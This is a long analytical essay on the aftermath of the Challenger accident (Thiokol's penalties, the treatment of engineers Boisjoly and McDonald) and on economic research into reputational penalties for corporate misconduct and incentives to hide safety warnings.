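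GAO ties the $10 million to the loss of the crew or the shuttle, which would have given Thiokol's managers a reason to be careful. Some press accounts instead describe it as a penalty for delaying a launch, which would have given them a reason on January 27 to approve the flight.

Even after the deduction, the most that Thiokol could earn under the contract rose from $84.4 million to $86 million, but the company had to do far more work for the money. The estimated cost of the contract more than doubled, from $594.1 million to $1,367 million, so the maximum fee fell from about 14 percent of the cost to about 6 percent. Most of the increase in cost came from roughly $505 million of redesign and recovery work, for which NASA reimbursed Thiokol's costs but paid no fee. At the 10 percent profit that Maloney and Mulherin assumed, Thiokol gave up about $50 million on this work, five times the sum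 reported in the news.

In *Accountability*, Boisjoly dismissed the unpaid fee because he expected Thiokol to make it up once production resumed. Thiokol estimated in April 1988 that further changes would raise its maximum fee to $109.2 million, but those changes also added about $450 million to the contract's cost. The figures do not show that Thiokol was recovering the lost profit through higher prices.

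One clause in the contract did distinguish misconduct from error. NASA normally had to reimburse Thiokol for correcting a defect, even when it paid no fee. But if the defect resulted from fraud, lack of good faith or willful misconduct by the company's managers, NASA could make Thiokol bear the whole cost. Thiokol therefore stood to lose potentially hundreds of millions of dollars more from willful misconduct than from an honest mistake. The clause concerned the reasons the joint fell short of its specifications, so the decision to launch might not have triggered it. GAO does not list it among the remedies that NASA considered.

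The Justice Department settled with four of the seven families for at least $750,000 each, of which Thiokol paid 60 percent. Neither the company nor the government admitted liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *4 Challenger Families Get Settlement*. After the 1967 launch pad fire, the builder of the Apollo spacecraft had paid $350,000 to one astronaut's widow and $150,000 to each of the other two families. The Challenger payments were larger, but prices had roughly tripled since then.

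*Morton-Thiokol: Getting Off Easy* (Bell, 1986), a student column in the Harvard Crimson, argued that Thiokol had escaped lightly. Bell noted that $10 million was a tenth of what the financier Ivan Boesky had been fined, and that public outcry against the company was "virtually non-existent". He also wrote that NASA was considering a $75 million incentive award, but the incentive fees that GAO later recorded for work before the accident came to only $9.3 million. His anger at the $10 million was easier to justify, because the public was paying far more than Thiokol. The $505 million that NASA reimbursed for the redesign, the investigation and the replacement of destroyed motor parts came from taxpayers.

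### What happened to the managers

By the end of 1986 Mulloy, Reinartz, Hardy and Lucas had all retired from Marshall, as had James Kingsbury, who ran the center's engineering laboratories. *The Recovery* attributes their departures partly to the pressure of the investigations. At congressional hearings that summer, Senator Ernest Hollings said that Mulloy had "either misled or lied" to the commission, and blamed Lucas's policies for "a cancer at Marshall". Senator Donald Riegle wanted disciplinary action against every person who had not behaved properly.

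NASA's historians consider this scapegoating. Headquarters had learned about the O-rings at the August 1985 briefing, and James Fletcher, who became head of NASA again in 1986, testified that headquarters was at least as much to blame as the rest of the agency. Mulloy accepted responsibility for the accident but told the Los Angeles Times he soon realized other NASA officials would escape it. If he was right, the penalty depended partly on who was present when the decision was made, so it is a weaker deterrent for senior people who hear of a problem at a briefing and leave the decision to someone else.

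One astronaut's widow named Mulloy in a $1 billion lawsuit, but the case later went on without him. After he retired, he moved to Washington and worked as a paid adviser to several parts of the government, including NASA. By his own account, his connections in the space program made this work lucrative. Lucas retired in Huntsville, where Marshall is located, and told a reporter who called him in 2003, "This is ancient history."

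Thiokol's managers faced similar consequences. Kilminster left the space program and helped design the explosive devices that inflate car air bags. According to Boisjoly, everyone at Thiokol and Marshall involved in the decision, which would include Mason and Lund, had either changed jobs or retired "without any penalty for his actions", which he called "zero accountability". Boisjoly was suing both organizations when he wrote that, and forced early retirement can itself be a penalty. But the careers of Mulloy and Kilminster support his main point, because after losing positions and standing, they found other work or lived on their pensions.

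Several of them also lived with remorse. Kilminster told the Los Angeles Times 17 years later that he had a clear conscience but thought about the accident almost every day. Lovingood, who had suspected on the afternoon of January 27 that Thiokol wanted a delay, could not watch a shuttle launch for years and felt that he could never again make an engineering decision that put a life at risk. These feelings may have been the worst consequence for any of them, but they came from the deaths and would have followed even if the warning had stayed secret. They also troubled people who had tried to prevent the launch. Ebeling's daughter recalled in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned* that he was certain the crew would die and beat his hands on the dashboard as they drove to work on the morning of the launch.

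### The engineers who testified

Before the closed hearing of February 14, Thiokol's lawyers advised its witnesses to answer only yes or no and volunteer nothing. Boisjoly wrote in *Post-Disaster Treatment* that he, Thompson and McDonald ignored that advice. A few days later Boisjoly gave the commission a packet of his own memos, which upset the company's lawyer. He wrote that from mid-March managers asked him for technical information about the new joint but had someone else present it to NASA, sometimes after changing it. On May 1 Edwin Garrison, the president of Thiokol's aerospace business, rebuked him in front of colleagues for airing the company's "dirty laundry". Garrison added that they should continue to tell the truth but think about the best way to put it.

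The next day Rogers asked Boisjoly and McDonald about their current jobs. They said Thiokol had moved them to positions where they no longer dealt with NASA, and that they saw this as punishment. The commission released their testimony. More than 30 Democratic senators protested in a letter, and NASA's inspector general opened an investigation.

Thiokol denied that it had punished anyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished* reported that Garrison told two senators this in person and said that NASA had nothing to do with the transfers. Thiokol's chairman, Charles Locke, had just made the denial harder to believe by telling the Wall Street Journal that things would be different once the commission had finished, because the company did not pay people to "wander around the country gossiping with people".

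Locke gave a fuller explanation to a House committee in June. He said McDonald had spoken "candidly, but harshly" about NASA, and the company had wanted to avoid friction with the agency during the redesign. He apologized for his own remarks to the press and admitted that Thiokol should have considered how the transfers would look. But he had also confirmed that Thiokol moved McDonald because of McDonald's statements during the investigation. Whether or not the company meant to punish him, its other employees could see what happened to someone who spoke frankly about an important customer.

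By then Thiokol faced a threat in Congress worse than a $10 million deduction. On May 14 Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced a joint resolution to ban the company from NASA contracts until someone had determined how it had treated the whistleblowers. The Congressional Record's *Morton Thiokol, Inc* (1986) lists it as a temporary ban. Thiokol had made a profit of $119.5 million the previous year, about a fifth of it from the shuttle, so a ban would have put about $24 million of profit a year at risk.

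Michigan Public's *Remembering Allan McDonald* credits this threat with changing the company's mind. Thiokol made McDonald a vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joints. He retired in 2001 after 42 years with the company. Boisjoly, however, wrote that McDonald got only his old job back, that a press release made this look like a promotion, and that the people now directing the redesign were the ones who would not face up to the original fault. He added that some colleagues who had kept silent were promoted.

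The two accounts may describe different times. When McDonald appeared before the House committee in June 1986, his title was director of a task force that Locke said would lead the redesign. Boisjoly wrote his account no later than 1988, and McDonald may have become vice president after the events it describes. McDonald told the Los Angeles Times in 2003 that his career had suffered for a long time, so the promotion did not make up for all the harm.

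Thiokol formally restored Boisjoly's contact with NASA, but he found the atmosphere so hostile that he left in July 1986. He went on sick leave and then on long-term disability, which paid 60 percent of his former salary for two years. He sued Thiokol for $1 billion and NASA for $10 million, and accused NASA of trying to blacklist him from the industry. He later worked as a forensic engineer and lectured on engineering ethics. Boisjoly had warned Lund in writing six months before the accident, yet he arguably lost more of his career over it than Mulloy did.

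### Was it worse to have been warned?

During the commission's investigation, some officials at Marshall looked for a cause other than the cold. Kingsbury pointed to the assembly of the failed joint. The segments had sagged out of round during the rail journey from Utah, and workers had used a special tool to force the upper one into shape. If the resulting tight fit alone caused the leak, the shuttle might have exploded on a warm day too, and the managers would not have been wrong to reject the warning about the cold. Boisjoly recalled that NASA also spent two or three weeks trying to show that a photograph of the joint revealed a twisted O-ring. He had told NASA officials that it showed a smear of grease, and they eventually agreed.

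Boisjoly thought NASA was trying to play down the cold. But the officials may have found their theories plausible, since the agency's accident team listed the joint's tight fit among many contributing factors. The commission found no causal connection between tight joints and O-ring damage. An assembly fault would have been a more comfortable answer for the managers, because nobody had warned them about one on January 27.

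Wiley Bunn, who ran Marshall's quality office, said that if his own staff had overlooked a defect, "it would have been better for NASA", for Marshall and for the people who decided to fly. *The Recovery* quotes the remark, which is more credible because Bunn would have taken the blame for such a lapse. He did not think that his colleagues had willfully disregarded a danger. The laboratories had judged the joint safe, and his inspectors had no reason to lie down in front of the truck, he said, because "the truck wasn't even coming". But people had studied the fault for years and misjudged it. Even as an honest mistake, this embarrassed Marshall more than an unnoticed fault would have, because there was a record of someone pointing out the problem.

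Marshall's managers found that calling the decision an honest mistake helped them little. After testifying in February, they defended the launch in a series of interviews. Lucas told reporters that, given what the managers said they had known, "it was a sound decision to launch". Journalists treated this as arrogance and a refusal to admit error, and one commission member called the managers' defense "totally insensitive". The managers concluded that talking to the press had done more harm than good.

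Thiokol's experience also suggests that people cared about how a company treated a warning, although the evidence comes mostly from what the company did after the accident. The known financial penalties for the failed joint can't be divided between a bad design and a bad decision, but Markey's resolution was explicitly about the two engineers. Boisjoly recalled Locke saying at a private meeting on May 16 that the company had been doing fine until the engineers testified about their new assignments, and that this had hurt it more than all the earlier disclosures. In this account, Locke blamed the testimony rather than the transfers. Boisjoly was not a neutral witness, but the remark fits the timing, since Markey had introduced his resolution two days earlier.

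## When does a damaged reputation cost a company money?

Thiokol's losses alone do not show what a damaged reputation costs, but economists have studied hundreds of other companies whose misconduct became public. They compared the fall in each company's share price with its fines and damages. Shares fall much further than these legal costs can explain after some kinds of misconduct, while the legal costs explain the whole fall after others. The difference seems to depend mainly on whether a company harmed the people it does business with or somebody else.

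### Separating reputation from other costs

An event study starts from how a company's shares usually move. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used about a year of trading, ending two days before the news, to estimate how closely each share normally followed the market. The "abnormal return" on a given day is then

AR = R − (α + βRₘ)

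where R is the share's return that day and Rₘ is the return on the whole market. β measures how strongly the share usually responds to the market, and α is its usual drift when the market stands still. Suppose a share has no drift and normally moves 1.2 percent for each 1 percent move in the market. If it drops 5 percent on a day when the market drops 1 percent, its abnormal return is −3.8 percent. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over the few days around the news, then multiply the total by the company's market value to express the loss in money.

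That loss still mixes several things together. If a company has exaggerated its profits, its shares were too expensive, and they would fall to their proper price even if everyone forgave it. Investors also expect fines and lawsuits. The reputational loss is whatever remains:

reputational loss = total fall in value − correction of the inflated price − legal costs

The finance professor Jonathan Karpoff gives Xerox as an example in his 2012 survey of this research, *Does Reputation Work to Discipline Corporate Misconduct?* The copier company had exaggerated its profits by recording revenue from leased machines too early. As the news came out, Xerox lost about $5.0 billion in market value:

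| Part of the loss | Amount | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of the inflated share price | $1.039 billion | 21 percent |
| Legal costs | $0.523 billion | 10 percent |
| Remainder, counted as reputational loss | about $3.44 billion | 69 percent |

In this calculation, reputational damage is the profit a company can expect to lose because customers, lenders, suppliers or employees will demand better terms or go elsewhere. Public disgust counts only if it changes how these groups deal with the company, or if investors expect that it will.

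### Deceived investors and customers

Xerox was fairly typical of companies that mislead investors. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 cases in which US authorities took action against a company for misstating its accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38 percent of their market value over the days when news of the misconduct came out. The paper attributed 24.5 percent of that loss to the correction of the inflated share price, 8.8 percent to legal penalties, and the remaining two thirds or so to damaged reputation. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08, of which $2.71 was reputational.

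The breakdown comes from the 384 companies with enough data. A few very large ones dominate the dollar figures, so the average loss was $397 million while the median was $21 million. Still, losses were larger at companies that depend more on unwritten promises, such as a promise to support a product after selling it, which supports the reputational explanation.

News of an American fraud tends to come out in pieces. The average case lasted more than four years, so researchers have to add up the market's reactions to many announcements and estimate what investors expected the courts to do. The effect of a damaged reputation is easier to isolate in Britain. Between 2001 and 2011, British regulators normally kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the misconduct and the penalty on the same day. Shareholders very rarely sued afterward. Armour, Mayer and Polo began with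 341 announcements and removed those that concerned individuals or unlisted companies, had leaked beforehand, or coincided with other news. In the remaining 40, the company's shares fell by an average of 1.68 percent over three days.

Fines took 0.15 percent of a company's value and compensation another 0.12 percent, which left a reputational loss of 1.41 percent. This is the basis for the claim that reputational losses are nearly nine times as large as fines. Measured against fines and compensation together, the ratio is about five. Compensation matters because it can be far larger than the fine. Abbey Life, an insurer owned by Lloyds, paid a £1 million fine for selling customers unsuitable mortgage products, but the compensation came to £140 million.

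The average also combined two very different results. In 26 of the cases, the company had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products or delaying bad news, and its shares fell by 2.62 percent on average. In the other 14, the company had harmed people outside the business, for example by neglecting its checks on money laundering. Shares in those companies rose by an average of 0.24 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, even though their fines were slightly larger relative to their size.

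The estimate comes from only fourteen cases and is so uncertain that the true effect could be a fall of around 2 percent. When Armour and colleagues put back most of the cases they had excluded, the fall for companies that had harmed customers or investors shrank to 1.32 percent and was no longer statistically significant on one of their two tests. The gap between the two groups remained, however, and it matches earlier findings from the United States.

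### Why pollution costs so little reputation

Companies that break environmental laws also lose market value, but *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that they lose about as much as they pay in fines, damages and clean-up costs, which leaves almost no reputational loss. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the work, confirmed the original result and found no significant reputational loss in more recent cases either.

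Karpoff's survey explains the pattern by distinguishing a company's counterparties from third parties. Counterparties do business with the company as customers, investors, employees or suppliers, while third parties have no dealings with it but can still be harmed by it. When a company cheats one customer, the others learn that it might cheat them too, so they pay less or leave. When a factory poisons a river, its customers may disapprove, but they still receive the same quality of goods and have no new reason to fear for themselves.

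This may also explain why Thiokol's share price did not visibly drop a second time in February 1986. NASA, its most important customer, had heard the engineers' warning before the public did, so it learned little new about Thiokol from the bad press.

If the explanation is right, reputation gives the least protection to people who have no business relationship with a company and so cannot punish it by leaving. In *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets* (VoxEU), Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are third parties, to make up for the missing reputational loss. In the United States, however, Brady and colleagues found that average legal penalties for pollution had risen but had shrunk relative to the value of the companies paying them.

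Customers and employees might also care about strangers. Investors have paid more attention to companies' social conduct since most of these cases took place, so older results could be out of date. Engelen, Enneking and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Are Firms Penalized for Their Involvement in Human Rights Violations?*, using accusations that multinational companies had been involved in abuses abroad. The companies faced almost no legal penalties, so nearly any fall in their share prices would have been reputational, but the researchers found no effect. This fits Karpoff's explanation, although some investors may not have believed the accusations, which were not official findings.

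*Hacking corporate reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason to doubt that the line is so sharp. Shares fell by 1 to 1.5 percent around data breaches, as the counterparty explanation would predict, since hackers often steal the records of customers or employees. But shares fell by a similar amount around 2,700 other damaging events, which included a much wider range of environmental and social problems, and companies also lost customers at a higher rate after those events. The 1 to 1.5 percent is the whole fall in value, however, so part of it may reflect expected fines or repair costs. Harm to third parties may cost a company some business, but the figures do not measure how much.

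After a breach, the companies improved their computer security, and when the breach had exposed employees' records, they raised wages by up to $1,200 per worker. They also gave an extra $1.85 million a year to charity for four years. Unlike better security, donations do not make another breach less likely, so a company under reputational pressure can spend money on looking better without becoming safer.

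### Plane crashes

Airline crashes are more like the Challenger accident than false accounts are. Passengers are an airline's customers and have a strong reason to avoid a careless one, so a crash that was the airline's fault should damage its reputation. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney, who later helped study Thiokol's shares, tested this in 1989 by comparing 34 crashes caused by pilot error with 22 for which the airline was not to blame. The airline's shares fell by about 2.3 percent in the two days after a pilot-error crash and by roughly half as much after the others, but the second estimate was so imprecise that the two groups may not have differed at all. Higher insurance premiums accounted for between a third and a half of the loss after a pilot-error crash.

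In a 1988 study, Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman examined whether airlines lost passengers after crashes. While the government controlled fares and routes, crashes had almost no effect on demand. After deregulation in 1978, an airline that had a fatal crash lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, spread over four months, but this estimate was based on only 13 crashes and was barely distinguishable from chance. Travelers' fear also faded quickly. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, about one in three people who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight avoided the aircraft for the first two weeks, but bookings had almost recovered within eight weeks.

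Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, describes how an airline's losses from a crash affect what it spends on preventing one. In his model, the expected cost of safety on each flight is

ESC(S) = e(S) + (1 − S)D

where 1 − S is the probability of a crash, e(S) is the cost of precautions such as training and maintenance, and D is what a crash would cost the airline. An airline that wants to keep this total as low as possible adds precautions until the next one would cost more than the losses it prevents. Reputational damage increases D, so it justifies more precautions. Harm to anyone whom the airline need not compensate, and whose suffering does not put off its customers, is missing from D altogether.

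An airline might take more precautions if passengers would pay more for a safer flight. But passengers cannot tell which airlines are more careful, so they have little reason to pay extra. For the same reason, an airline that cuts back on precautions may keep their business for a while. Savage adds that crashes seem to have a limited long-term effect on share prices. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein found large movements in airline share prices after accidents, but attributed them to short-term trading and concluded that these movements gave airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

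These results weaken the case for reputation as a safeguard, even when the victims are customers. Investors in a company with false accounts can see from the corrected figures that it misled them. A single crash gives passengers much less information about whether an airline is careless, and most of them have never seen its maintenance records or heard its engineers' warnings.

### Volkswagen and General Motors

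The cases of Volkswagen and General Motors (GM) are more puzzling. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. *Which Firms Get Punished for Unethical Behavior?* (Carberry, Engelen and Van Essen, 2018) cites press figures showing that Volkswagen's shares fell 50 percent within a week. GM's shares fell only 1.8 percent in a week in April 2014, after news of legal action over faulty ignition switches. Investigators later connected those switches to 124 deaths, and people inside GM had known about the fault for more than a decade.

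Karpoff's explanation seems to predict the opposite, because the faulty switches endangered GM's own customers, while the extra exhaust from Volkswagen's diesels mostly harmed people who had never bought one. But Volkswagen had also deceived its customers, many of whom had paid for a cleaner car than they received, so they had a reason to distrust the company even if they didn't care about air pollution.

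Timing and legal costs make the comparison less useful. GM had begun recalling cars in February 2014, so investors had had two months to react. The company had acknowledged only 13 deaths by then, and the count of 124 dates from 2015. Volkswagen's fraud came as a surprise, and US fines alone could in theory have reached about $18 billion. The 50 percent figure also looks too high, since Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in the first two trading days and then steadied. Both figures include expected legal costs, so they don't show which company lost more from damage to its reputation.

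Carberry, Engelen and Van Essen used the two companies only as an introduction, and studied 345 cases of misconduct by European companies between 1995 and 2005. They wrote on the London School of Economics' business blog that the amount of press coverage made no difference to how far shares fell, though they had expected more coverage to bring larger falls. Shares fell further when the first reports came from a formal investigation or included an estimate of the harm. They also fell further when reports blamed the company as a whole rather than a few employees, perhaps because a company can dismiss a few employees more easily than it can change how it operates.

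A written warning that managers overruled could make it clear that the company is to blame, which ambiguous news does not. The warning shows that the company knew of the danger, and makes the harm harder to present as bad luck or one person's mistake. Carberry and colleagues did not test the effect of such warnings separately, and GM's small loss shows that years of inside knowledge do not guarantee a large one.

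### How reliable is the subtraction?

The reputational loss is what remains after subtracting the other losses, so any error in those figures distorts it. Karpoff and colleagues used the assets that companies later wrote off to estimate how far false accounts had inflated the share price. If a write-off covered only part of the exaggeration, the calculation counts the rest as lost reputation. The share price may also fall because the news reveals that the business was weaker than investors thought, or forces the company to give up a profitable practice. The British study checked for lost profits by comparing misconduct that clearly made money with misconduct that did not. It found no difference in the reputational loss, but the comparison involved only 26 cases.

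Some errors instead make the estimated losses too low. The American study counted losses only on days with identifiable news and had no figures for companies after their shares stopped trading. About a third of the companies went bankrupt during the study, so their shareholders probably lost more than the estimate includes. Choosing a representative set of cases is also hard. Armour, Mayer and Polo mention a later study of many corporate lawsuits that found smaller reputational losses, possibly because it included less serious offenses.

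These studies count only companies that got caught, which is the more important problem for deterrence. Suppose a company inflates its value by a dollar and keeps the dollar unless someone finds out. If exposure costs it that dollar and another $3.08, as in the American cases, the fraud loses money on average only when the chance of detection is above about 25 percent (1 ÷ 4.08). Nobody knows the real chance. Karpoff, Lee and Martin made a rough estimate by comparing the number of enforcement cases with the number of companies that had corrected their published accounts. They got 40 percent, or 80 percent if half of the corrections were innocent.

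That estimate leaves out companies whose false accounts were never corrected. VoxEU cites another study's estimate that about 15 percent of companies commit fraud in a given year. In the period that Karpoff, Lee and Martin examined, US authorities took action against only 0.32 percent of listed companies a year. The two figures use different definitions of fraud, and the enforcement figure counts a fraud that lasts several years only once. But even if the average fraud lasted five years, authorities would be catching only about one in ten. At that rate, a reputational loss of the size Karpoff, Lee and Martin measured would not make fraud unprofitable.

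The threat of a loss did not deter any of the companies in these studies, since all of them committed the misconduct. It may have deterred others, but event studies can't detect this, because when a company decides not to falsify its accounts, or listens to a warning, there is no announcement to study.

### What managers and directors lose

Shareholders lose money when a company's value falls, but its managers decide whether to take the risk. The managers may own shares too, but they are likely to think first about keeping their jobs and staying out of prison. Authorities named 2,381 individuals in the 585 American accounting cases, about four per case. They brought criminal proceedings against 558 people but only 41 companies.

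In a companion paper, *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin tracked 2,206 people whom authorities held responsible for misstated accounts between 1978 and 2006. By the time enforcement ended, 93 percent had lost their jobs, and companies had openly fired most of them. They also lost money on their own shares and faced restrictions on future employment. Twenty-eight percent faced criminal charges, with prison sentences that averaged 4.3 years.

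These penalties are severe, but they fell on people regulators had already singled out, mostly in cases that included fraud charges. They are a poor guide to what happens to a manager who overrules a safety warning and can plausibly call it an honest mistake, as the managers at Thiokol and Marshall did. Personal penalties also don't necessarily follow the share price. Volkswagen's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned within days of the emissions announcement. GM dismissed 15 employees over the ignition switches even though its shares had barely moved.

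Outside directors, who oversee a company without running it, seem to face less danger, though the evidence is mixed. Karpoff, Lee and Martin cite two studies that found little sign of damage to directors' reputations after fraud lawsuits against their companies, and a third, from 2006, that found these directors lost seats on other companies' boards. Directors can also be personally liable under Delaware law, which governs many American companies because they are registered there, if their company breaks the law and exposes shareholders to large penalties. Karpoff and his co-authors suggested that courts might increase that liability if they counted the reputational loss as well as the fines.

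## Why might fear of exposure lead people to hide a warning?

Event studies measure what a company loses once outsiders know about its misconduct. Someone who has just received an internal safety warning also has to weigh the consequences of speaking up, which may include postponing a launch, recalling a product or annoying a customer. Those consequences are immediate and almost certain, while the consequences of keeping quiet come later, and only if somebody traces harm back to the warning.

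### When hiding pays

Let D be the immediate cost of speaking up, p the chance that someone later traces the ignored warning, and L the loss if that happens. A person who cares only about these costs will hide the warning when

D > p × L

Hiding a warning pays only if the probability of exposure is less than the cost of speaking up divided by the cost of exposure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that speaking up would cost a company $50 million and exposure would cost it $2 billion. Hiding the warning then pays for the company only if the probability of exposure is below 2.5 percent. A manager there might lose $1 million in bonuses and promotion prospects by speaking up, and $5 million if exposed, so hiding it pays for the manager if the probability is below 20 percent. If the probability is 10 percent, the company's expected loss from hiding the warning is $200 million, four times the cost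 of speaking up. The manager's expected loss is $500,000, half the cost of speaking up, so the manager has a reason to hide a warning that the shareholders would want to hear about.

Fear of exposure can also lower p, because people who dread it may keep a warning out of writing or tell fewer colleagues. If L doubles from $2 billion to $4 billion, but employees become so much more careful that p falls from 3 percent to 1 percent, the expected loss from hiding drops from $60 million to $40 million. Speaking up costs $50 million, so doubling the penalty makes hiding the cheaper choice.

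Public anger can raise D as well as L. If outsiders react as angrily to a voluntary admission as to a discovered cover-up, both rise by the same amount. That always makes hiding more attractive, because a company that speaks up pays the extra amount for certain, while a company that hides the warning pays it only if it gets caught. With p at 5 percent, the invented company would speak up, since that costs $50 million against an expected loss of $100 million from hiding. If public anger adds $100 million to both D and L, speaking up costs $150 million against an expected $105 million for hiding, so the company would hide the warning.

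Lawyers in a case against Chrysler accused the company of making much the same calculation. Six-year-old Sergio Jimenez died in 1994 when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash and he was thrown out. Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* quotes the lawyers' claim that Chrysler's senior officials had decided that admitting and fixing the fault "would be more expensive, in terms of bad publicity and lost sales," than concealing it and fighting the lawsuits. Chrysler maintained that the latch posed no significant risk. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, but an appeals court later overturned the award.

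### Why outsiders don't always read silence as bad news

Hiding a warning would achieve little if outsiders assumed the worst about anyone who kept quiet. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that outsiders should do so. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates the argument with students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent students average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would look better by revealing theirs. Once they do, the silent students' average falls to 2.45, and those above it reveal theirs too. Economists call this process unraveling, and it continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain by disclosing.

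Unraveling requires that disclosure be truthful and free, and that outsiders know the silent party has something to disclose. The last condition nearly held for Marshall's managers in February 1986, since everyone knew they could explain the launch decision. When NASA headquarters barred people working on the investigation from giving interviews, the national media saw the ban as an attempt to cover up a scandal, according to *The Recovery*.

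The accounting theorist Ronald Dye explained why concealment often survives. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), he asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price but not change the company's future earnings. He answered that outsiders may not know whether a manager has the information at all. A firm with nothing to report also stays silent, and it cannot prove that it has nothing. Because such firms are average on the whole, outsiders judge silent firms less harshly than they would judge a firm that disclosed the worst results, so firms with bad results can hide by staying silent.

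The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose results are spread evenly from 0, the worst, to 1, the best, and that a firm holds a result with probability q. The firm will publish any result that is better than the value outsiders assign to silence. At the cutoff T the two are equal, so

T = [(1 − q) × ½ + qT × T/2] / [(1 − q) + qT]

The right side is the average value of all silent firms. Of all firms, a fraction 1 − q have no result and are worth ½ on average, while a fraction qT are hiding a result between 0 and T and are worth T/2 on average. The solution follows from the general condition in Smith's lecture and is T = s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − q).

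| Chance that a firm holds a result | Results that firms hide | Share of silent firms that are hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | Worst 41 percent | 29 percent |
| 90 percent | Worst 24 percent | 68 percent |
| 99 percent | Worst 9 percent | 90 percent |

Even when 99 percent of firms have a result, those with the worst results still do better by keeping quiet. Outsiders suspect silent firms of hiding a result, and they are right about nine in ten of them, but they can only judge the group by its average, which is better than most of the results it conceals. This is bad for safety because the hidden results are the ones people most need to know.

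On the morning of the Challenger launch, Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, heard nothing from Marshall about the O-rings, so he could not tell whether anyone had objected. People outside an AI company often have the same problem because they may not know which dangers it has tested for. If a system card does not mention a danger, the company may have found a problem and left it out, or it may never have looked.

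Smith points out that in many real cases outsiders know that managers have the information. Managers can still stay silent in these cases if disclosure is costly. In a model that Robert Verrecchia published in 1983, a firm pays a fixed cost c to disclose, so it discloses only when its result exceeds the value of staying silent by at least c. If results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the cutoff T satisfies T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, the firm therefore hides the worst fifth of results. The cost could be the expense of verifying a result or the help that disclosure gives competitors. A harsh public reaction to honest admissions would have the same effect if every admission drew it.

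Laboratory evidence suggests that many people do not draw the right conclusion from silence, contrary to the assumption in these models. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had some participants decide whether to reveal private information and others guess what it was. The first group revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many in the second group were not suspicious enough of silence unless they repeatedly learned how their earlier guesses had turned out. The first group predicted this lack of suspicion fairly accurately, and how much they withheld was closely related to their predictions. The public gets little such feedback on safety, because most hidden warnings never come to light.

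Yet managers do release bad news, and more often than the standard models explain. Smith suggests that some want a reputation for being forthcoming and others fear lawsuits over late disclosure. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) offers a more general explanation, in which the cost of disclosure varies and only the firm knows it. Some firms may even benefit from disclosing. Uncertainty about the cost, not just its average level, can lead firms to release bad news systematically.

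### When leaks and damages make silence more valuable

A greater risk of leaks should discourage hiding, since it raises p. But if bad news usually leaks, investors take the absence of a leak as a sign that there is no bad news, and they pay more for the company's shares. Schaefer (2022) showed that this gives an informed manager a stronger incentive to withhold information, even though it is harder to hide, so the overall effect could go either way. Managers who care about the long-term share price are less vulnerable to the market's reaction, because they can respond to a leak by publishing the information.

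Penalties for withholding information can backfire for a related reason. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, considered a seller who must compensate buyers if an investigator finds that he hid information. For example, buyers might pay $10 million for an asset if its owner said nothing, but only $6 million if they knew the bad news. Suppose the owner has a 30 percent chance of getting caught and would then pay damages of twice the $4 million overpayment. The expected damages are 0.3 × $8 million, or $2.4 million, so hiding the news still brings an expected net gain of $1.6 million.

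Somewhat larger damages would not stop this owner from hiding the news, but they would make the asset more attractive to buyers, who can expect more compensation if the owner has deceived them. Buyers will therefore pay more for an asset whose owner is silent, which gives owners with moderately bad news, who would have disclosed it before, a reason to keep quiet too. Dye found that disclosure became less frequent as damages rose, under a wide range of assumptions.

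This result depends on two conditions that may not hold for safety warnings. The expected damages must be smaller than the overpayment, and they must go to the people who set the price. If a product injures a stranger, damages paid to that stranger would not make buyers willing to pay more for it. Schaefer and Dye therefore give reasons not to assume that a larger penalty or a more likely leak always leads people to disclose more warnings, but they do not show that either one usually has the opposite effect.

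### Is it safer not to ask?

A company can also make sure it never receives a warning, so that it has none to hide. If juries punish a company more severely for having studied a danger, its lawyers may prefer that nobody study it.

American carmakers had grounds for this worry. In a 1973 memo, Edward Ivey, an engineer at GM, estimated how much it was worth spending to prevent fires after crashes. He valued each death at $200,000, which came to $2.20 per new car, although he added that "a human fatality is really beyond value". The memo resurfaced in a lawsuit over a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu in which six people were severely burned. The plaintiffs argued that moving the fuel tank would have prevented the fire for $8.59 per car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded them $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the judge later cut to about $1.1 billion. One juror told reporters that people were "just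 like numbers" to GM.

Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, agrees that GM set too low a value on preventing a death. Economists at the time of the trial put that value at about $7 million, based on the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. At that value, moving the tank would have been worth $77 per car, and GM's own method would have favored the repair. But Viscusi doubts that a better analysis would have satisfied the jury, and he tested this on almost 700 people eligible for jury service.

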